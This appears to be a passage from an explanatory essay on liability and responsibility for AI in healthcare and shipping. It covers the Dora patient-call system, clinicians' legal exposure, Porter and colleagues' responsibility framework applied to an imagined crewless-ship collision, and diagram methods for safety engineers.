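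A claim against Ufonia would be much harder. The patient would have to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, probably with expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Where it does apply, courts assess the defect at the time of supply, which excludes later updates. Producers can also argue that the state of the art did not allow them to discover the defect. The clinician could seek a contribution from Ufonia, but she would face the same difficulties, and Ufonia's contract might exclude such claims.

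*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit harms the clinician professionally and personally even if the employer pays, and that developers who are never liable have little incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires. That gives patients a reason to care about liability too. The risk is still a prediction from the structure of the law rather than a pattern in decided cases. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) illustrates it with two hypothetical cases and notes that negligence claims can take years to appear.

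### Information instead of recommendations

*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a white paper with Porter as lead author, examined whether a different design would leave clinicians less exposed. The researchers asked 21 clinicians to hold three mock consultations each, with actors as patients, and to decide whether to start insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. They wrote the mock AI's outputs in advance and, in some scenarios, made them contradict clinical guidance. They compared six arrangements, including one without AI, one with an AI that gave only a recommendation, and one with an AI that gave only relevant facts and risk figures.

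The clinicians generally preferred the facts without a recommendation. Some said that disagreeing with an AI recommendation made them doubt themselves. All expected to be liable if a patient came to harm.

Lawton and colleagues argue that an AI tool's recommendation puts a doctor at legal risk whether she accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it and the patient is harmed, a lawyer will ask why she ignored the computer. If she follows it and it is wrong, she is still the easiest person to sue. To protect herself, she may therefore follow advice that she considers second best, which they call "algorithmic deference". They advise hospitals to use AI tools that present information, and to wait for product liability reform before using tools that recommend treatment. They want clinicians to remain liable, but developers to share that liability.

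The study is better evidence of what clinicians prefer than of what is safest for patients. It divided about sixty consultations among six arrangements, roughly ten for each, and the white paper combines the outside reviewers' quality ratings across all the arrangements. Information without a recommendation can also put pressure on a doctor. One participant, whom the researchers list as using the version without recommendations, still felt guilty about disagreeing with it. If a hospital's rules require treatment above a certain risk score, the score is effectively a recommendation, and the white paper warns hospitals about this. Waiting for the law to change before using recommendations would also deprive patients of some that would help them.

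In the arrangement most like Dora, the AI talked to the patient, agreed a plan and sent it to the clinician for approval. Every clinician who tried it chose to see the patient. If ophthalmologists did the same after Dora's calls, the savings would disappear, though they might trust an AI more with a routine check than with a decision about insulin. Under a strict reading of the white paper's advice, Dora would report the patient's symptoms and leave the decision about discharge to a clinician. If the clinician spent a minute on each report, 80 patients would take 80 minutes, so the hospital could keep much of the saving.

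Great Britain has not yet made the reform that the white paper calls for. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), which sets the terms for a review, describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The consultation that followed includes a proposal to keep the existing defences and update them for digital products, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, which could preserve the state-of-the-art defence. The EU's new rules cover software and allow courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The Medical Protection Society expects them to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 and wants similar legislation for the whole UK. The society, which funded the work of Lawton and colleagues, helps doctors fight negligence claims, so it has an interest in developers paying a share.

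### How well PRAISE worked

The results were mixed by Porter's tests of success. Kaas and colleagues worked through the modules but did not finish the argument, because the top claim depends on whether the limits on autonomy are undue. They also had no common scale for comparing, say, a trainee's lost practice with a patient's convenience. They left out environmental damage and recommended further research on how safe the same calls are when people make them.

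The finding about clinicians is the best evidence that PRAISE uncovers problems other methods miss. But Porter and Habli had already published a paper with Lawton in 2020 about accountability for AI in health care, so they might have raised the subject whatever template they used. A stronger test would be to give PRAISE to a team that had never studied the problem.

There is less evidence that the case made Dora fairer. Kaas and colleagues propose adjustments but do not report that Ufonia or any hospital adopted them. Dora was already in routine use when they published, so the case came too late to inform the first decisions to deploy it.

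Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia. They knew the system well, and their interest in its success did not stop the team from recording an awkward finding. But the team had yet to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators, and planned further workshops to do so. These people might have asked for different remedies. A doctors' representative, for example, could have demanded that Ufonia compensate clinicians who are sued for following Dora's advice, a measure the 2025 white paper later recommended for AI companies in general. Agreement among the six authors is therefore weak evidence that no clinician could reasonably reject Dora.

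### What a language model would change

NHS patients usually still hear a version of Dora with a rule-based dialogue engine. It handles the English-language calls, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026). Ufonia has also developed a version that uses a large language model to conduct the conversation, and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London plans to test it in ten languages. A fixed algorithm will still decide whether the patient needs attention, so the 2023 claim that Dora relies on medically relevant facts may still hold. But the language model will summarise what the patient said, and a bad summary could produce the wrong decision even if the algorithm is sound. The model will also answer patients' questions, which adds bad advice to the list of hazards. The new version needs its own performance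 figures, because the 94% and 86% describe the first release of Dora.

Aftab's York doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), which Habli co-supervised, could help with the safety part of a new case. Aftab classifies how these agents fail and derives safety requirements for the whole system, its model and its data. Aftab then sets out the safety case in GSN and applies the method to a conversational agent used in NHS hospitals. An ethics team could place a case like this inside the non-maleficence module, but would still have to examine the effects on clinicians separately.

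The new version could help some of the patients whom the 2023 case identified as losing out. In May 2025, Sevgi and colleagues played a recorded call in Turkish to seven Turkish-speaking adults with limited English. The group accepted the idea for routine follow-up if certain requirements were met, including advance notice, proof that the call was genuine and access to a clinician for anything complex. Some liked being able to discuss their health without a relative or interpreter present. This was a design consultation rather than a PRAISE workshop, and seven people recruited through one charity cannot represent all Turkish speakers. The trial will also have to show that Dora understands each language, and its regional accents, well enough to be safe.

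The claims about deception and nudging need the most work. In 2023 the team concluded that Dora did not deceive patients, though it led some to change how they spoke. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compared test and trial calls from earlier and later versions. When an earlier version asked how they were, people typically paused and gave a short answer such as "good". With later versions they more often thanked Dora, and some asked how it was in return. Ufonia had changed the voice, the response time, the language model and its instructions together, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes affected people's replies.

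Patients who treat the call as a friendly conversation may volunteer more information, as one did by mentioning dry eyes, but they may also play down symptoms out of politeness or forget that they are talking to a machine. Ufonia could check for these effects by asking patients after the call who they thought had rung them, and by comparing what they told Dora with the results of an eye examination.

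## Accountability and responsibility for a fatal collision at sea

A patient who lost her sight after a call from Dora might want an explanation of what went wrong, and she might also want an apology or compensation. People call both "accountability". Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, separate giving an explanation from being held responsible, which means facing blame, praise, punishment or a demand for compensation.

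More people usually owe an explanation than face consequences. For example, if a hospital owed the legal duty to a victim, its employee may have to give evidence in court but not pay anything. Porter and colleagues worry that policymakers will concentrate on explanation, which would let a company disclose a great deal about its system and still avoid the consequences.

### Explaining a prescription of insulin

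Suppose an AI system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. A description reports what happened, which is that the system recommended insulin. A causal explanation identifies what produced an effect, such as the insulin lowering the patient's glucose. A normative explanation gives the reasons a decision was right, in this case that simpler treatments had failed and insulin was likely to preserve the patient's life.

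Explainable AI techniques help people describe how an opaque model works and give approximate causal explanations of its outputs. They can show, for example, that a patient's weight and age contributed most to a recommendation of insulin, or that the model would not have recommended it to a lighter patient. Neither fact shows that insulin was the right treatment. The model may rely on age only because age was correlated with insulin prescriptions in its training data, and the doctors who wrote those prescriptions may have been wrong. The people who developed the model or chose to use it have to give the reasons for the treatment, but Porter and colleagues warn that they may hide behind the technical data instead. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) adds that after-the-fact explanations may make the system look blameworthy and obscure its developers'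 role.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also hold that justifying a decision requires only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Justifiability may be enough when a hospital is deciding whether to use the model, but a court hearing a negligence claim after an injury still needs to know what caused the harm. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) emphasises whether people can explain their own decisions, which they can do even with an opaque system if it supports them and does not reduce them to checking its outputs. Lawton's white paper similarly advises giving clinicians information without a recommendation.

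Moral blame depends mainly on normative explanations. If engineers had good reasons for fitting automatic emergency braking, and the people affected could not reasonably reject those reasons, it would be unfair to blame the engineers for a rare injury that the brakes cause. Strict liability, by contrast, applies regardless of fault. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence because of their relationship, even if the employer did nothing wrong. One purpose of such rules is to compensate victims. Without them, according to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), people may treat harm from AI as an unfortunate accident and leave the victims to bear the loss.

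### "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O"

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues analyse this sentence one part at a time. The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence can be one of seven kinds. Six are the decisions, actions and omissions of humans and institutions, and the decisions*, actions* and omissions* of AI systems, where the asterisk distinguishes a machine's output from a person's choice. The seventh is a consequence, such as a collision or a death.

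Porter and her co-authors take four senses of "is responsible for" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart illustrated them with a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety (role). He insisted that the storms were responsible for the loss (cause), but the courts found him responsible (liability). He was also morally responsible for the deaths.

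| Sense | Meaning | Conditions or criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O | A was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for O |
| Role | A has a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with A's other duties |
| Legal liability | The law can punish A or make A pay | For most crimes, prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach, and resulting harm within the scope of the duty |
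| Moral attributability | A is an author of O | A caused O, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences |
| Moral accountability | A deserves blame or other moral sanction for O | O is attributable to A, and A fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care and respect |

The causal test is known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Suppose a boat has two leaks, each big enough to sink it. Fixing only one would not have saved the boat, so neither leak seems to be a cause if we consider only what would have happened without it. NESS counts both as causes, because each is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to sink the boat. NESS does not rank causes, which Porter and colleagues prefer because it avoids arguments about which cause mattered most.

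Moral responsibility has two rows because someone can be morally responsible for a harm without deserving blame for it. The engineers who fitted the emergency brakes may be morally responsible for a foreseeable injury, so it is reasonable to ask for their reasons, but they do not deserve blame if those reasons are good. Porter and her co-authors answer safety investigators who avoid the word "cause" altogether by noting that causing harm is not enough for blame either. They also treat causation as necessary for legal liability, but vicarious liability is an exception, since an employer can be liable for harm that only the employee caused.

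### How the ships collide

The framework's main example is an imaginary case in which a crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. She sees that it is on course to hit a crewed ship, but the connection fails before she can send a signal to change course.

The crewless ship detects the failure and switches to autonomous operation. Its collision-avoidance system identifies obstacles by combining data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and echo-sounders. It is raining heavily, and salt has built up on the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The system's neural network can still work when one source of data is poor, but the images are worse than those it was trained to handle. The network fails to classify the other ship in time, so the system does not work out how to avoid it.

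The crew of the other ship expect the crewless ship to follow the international rules for preventing collisions. Their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it is not going to turn, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

Porter and her co-authors pick one consequence, the deaths, and draw a diagram of its causes. These include the lost connection, the missing signal, the dirty cameras, the software's failures and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the software was safe to install. They then add each actor's duties, possible liability and moral responsibility.

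### The operator, the owner and the manufacturer

The operator had the task of steering the ship away and did not do it. The omission is not morally attributable to her, however clearly she foresaw the collision, because the connection was down and she could not have sent the signal. An investigator who considered only her role could easily turn her into a moral crumple zone.

Porter and colleagues then ask what else she could have done. Perhaps she could have warned the crewed ship and had a moral duty to do so. She knew about the danger and could have given the warning if she had a working radio. To be responsible for the deaths, her silence must also have been a cause of them, which depends on timing. The crew waited because they expected the other ship to turn, so they might have acted sooner if they had known nobody was controlling it. If a warning would have come too late, her silence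 did not cause the deaths, though it could still have been a breach of duty. An investigator should also check whether her employer had told her to warn other ships and given her the means.

The owner is easier to judge. It could have had the cameras cleaned, and rain and salt are ordinary at sea. Porter and her co-authors think the owner would probably have foreseen that poor maintenance raised the risk of a collision whenever the ship steered itself. The deaths are therefore plausibly attributable to the owner, and it is accountable if its maintenance fell below the standard of care that people expect. A ship may have several layers of owners, so somebody would have to find out who decided how often to inspect the cameras.

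For the manufacturer, the difficult condition is knowledge. The manufacturer could have decided not to install the system, unless its staff were acting under duress. Porter and her co-authors leave open whether it could have foreseen that the network's inevitable failures to classify some obstacles would lead to a fatal collision. It must have known that there would be failures, though not which ones. That seems enough if a general precaution was available. A ship that slows down for any large object on its radar does not need to identify the object, so a manufacturer that left out such a fallback could not easily claim ignorance.

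The law might distribute responsibility differently. Porter and her co-authors suppose that a lawyer wins a product liability claim against the manufacturer over the deaths. They suggest that a claimant may prefer to base the claim on the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a particular company would be much harder. In Britain, the owner could also be criminally liable for the ship's breach of the collision rules, without proof of a guilty state of mind, unless the owner had taken all reasonable precautions.

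### If everyone had taken care

The dirty cameras make it easy to find someone responsible in this case. Suppose instead that the owner had kept them clean, and the manufacturer had tested the system as well as anyone knew how and included sensible fallbacks, but the ship still failed because of a combination of waves and angles that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Several actors would have caused the deaths, but none would meet the knowledge condition, so the framework would identify a responsibility gap without closing it.

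Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to humans and institutions "unless we are to allow that responsibility can simply evaporate", but under their own conditions it can. In her thesis, Porter avoided this result by arguing that people who authorise a machine to act for them must answer for what it does. The 2025 framework has no such rule, but it offers a partial solution because people can be responsible for occurrences besides the deaths. The manufacturer decided to install the system, and the owner decided to send the ship to sea. The bereaved families can ask both companies to justify those decisions even if the deaths are attributable to nobody.

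The families may also have a claim to compensation. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that deciding who is to blame and deciding who must compensate the victim require different information, and that neither answer implies the other. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2025) separates everyday praise and blame from the rules that organisations use to encourage or penalise behaviour, and argues that such rules can bring moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot. For example, a shipping company could cut a senior manager's bonus after any collision, whether or not she was at fault. This would give her a reason to look for unnoticed dangers, though a heavy penalty would make her another crumple zone. Such a rule is compatible with the framework as long as nobody mistakes the penalty for a finding of moral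 blame.

Heilbrunn (2026) argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* that AI changes responsibility itself, and that this is a deeper problem than a lack of transparency or oversight. The careful version of the collision partly supports this, because even a complete explanation of the accident would not identify anyone to blame. The original version is a reason not to apply the argument to every case, because the owner could have cleaned the cameras.

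Porter and her co-authors also ask when engineers have taken enough care, given that no network will classify every obstacle correctly, but they leave the question to others. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) argues that holding people accountable can show whether they complied with a standard, but not what the standard should be. Until regulators or the industry set one, two investigators could agree on every fact about the manufacturer and still disagree about whether it was accountable.

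### Could the ship or the company be responsible?

The 2025 framework excludes the ship from moral responsibility on the ground that AI systems have no choice about what they do. The conclusion is plausible, but the reason is weak. In a modest sense the ship could have acted otherwise, because it might have turned if its cameras had been clean. A stricter test would require the ability to act otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, but some philosophers doubt that humans have this ability, and others deny that they need it to be responsible. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person who acts for her own reasons can be responsible even if someone was waiting to force her to do the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opinions differ on whether moral responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can have it.

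A better reason is that the collision-avoidance system does not understand that there are people on the other ship or why their deaths would matter. Porter and colleagues mention that other philosophers have cited lack of understanding as a reason. It is convincing for this ship, but it would need more argument for agents built on large language models, which can pursue complicated goals over long periods and discuss the ethics of what they are doing.

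Lechterman describes a middle position held by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They argue that an AI system cannot be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable for it, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Retraining the network after the collision would make the next voyage safer, but it would not give the families an apology or any money, and a company could cite the system's accountability to avoid providing either.

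The case for treating companies as agents is stronger. Porter and her co-authors reduce a company's agency to that of its members, but Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group decisions shows why this may be too simple. Suppose a company's three managers will approve a ship only if its cameras and its software are both safe. Anna thinks both are safe, Ben trusts only the cameras and Carla trusts only the software. If they vote on each part separately, both parts pass by two votes to one, and the company approves the ship although two of its three managers think it is unsafe.

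Porter could reply that all three managers are responsible for using that voting procedure, and that Ben and Carla should have objected to the result. This reply is reasonable for a small committee, but in a large company, one department may know about the salt and another about the limits of the network, while no individual knows enough to foresee a collision. If every individual had a good excuse, the reductive view would excuse the company too. It seems more natural to say that the company should have put the two facts together.

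### Diagrams for safety engineers

The notation for the ship diagrams comes from *What's my role?* (2024), a paper led by Philippa Ryan and written with Porter and colleagues. The paper combines the "Actor A" formula, from a 2023 preprint by Porter and others, with an existing notation for modelling people's tasks in risky operations. The team also adapted guidewords, which engineers use as prompts for imagining failures, to check whether each task might be missing, late, insufficient, in conflict with another task or assigned to the wrong person. Before the imaginary ship sailed, the guideword "missing" might have led someone to notice that nobody had the job of warning other ships if the connection failed.

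Labelling a diagram still takes judgement. In their 2024 model of the Tempe crash, Ryan and colleagues gave Uber only causal responsibility for its poor risk analysis, because the work was arguably done under pressure and not voluntarily. Pressure may excuse an individual engineer, but it can hardly excuse the company that put its own staff under that pressure. In a later version, the company is morally responsible, and individuals might cite the pressure in their defence.

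That version appears in a white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2025), *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. It replaces moral attributability and accountability with answerability. A person is answerable if it is appropriate to ask her to justify what she did. Whether she is to blame is a separate question, as it is in Porter's thesis. The change suits safety engineers, who want people to report mistakes without fear.

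The white paper also applies the method to biased data. Its example is a tool that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. Clinicians would use it as a second opinion. The training data came from ordinary patient records, with about 20 records from less deprived patients for every one from a highly deprived patient. About 15% of the data was missing for the highly deprived group, and about 5% for the others. The tool may therefore make more mistakes about highly deprived patients.

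It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the missing data. Clinic staff kept the records to treat patients, nobody had the task of collecting data to train an AI system, and a single missed test makes almost no difference. Ryan and colleagues respond by giving the developer a new duty to compensate for the bias, partly by estimating missing values, and to disclose the risk that remains. This makes the developer responsible for dealing with the gaps in the records, though it cannot settle who was responsible for them in the first place. The estimates could introduce new bias if they mostly reflect what is typical of better-off patients.

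The clinician would still be answerable for a wrong treatment, and might be liable, but she would at least know to question the tool's predictions for deprived patients. An injured patient would have difficulty bringing a claim against the developer, because the claim would first have to show causation. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can establish an unequivocal causal link between flawed training data and an opaque model's poor predictions.

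Other philosophers have suggested that responsibility gaps can be welcome, because they spare people unfair blame and the burden of hard decisions. Ryan and her co-authors reply that clarifying responsibilities in advance protects people from unfair blame and helps engineers learn from accidents. They report positive comments from experts, but when they wrote the white paper they had not tried the method on a real safety case. They also had not yet developed criteria for deciding whether someone is morally answerable or merely a cause.
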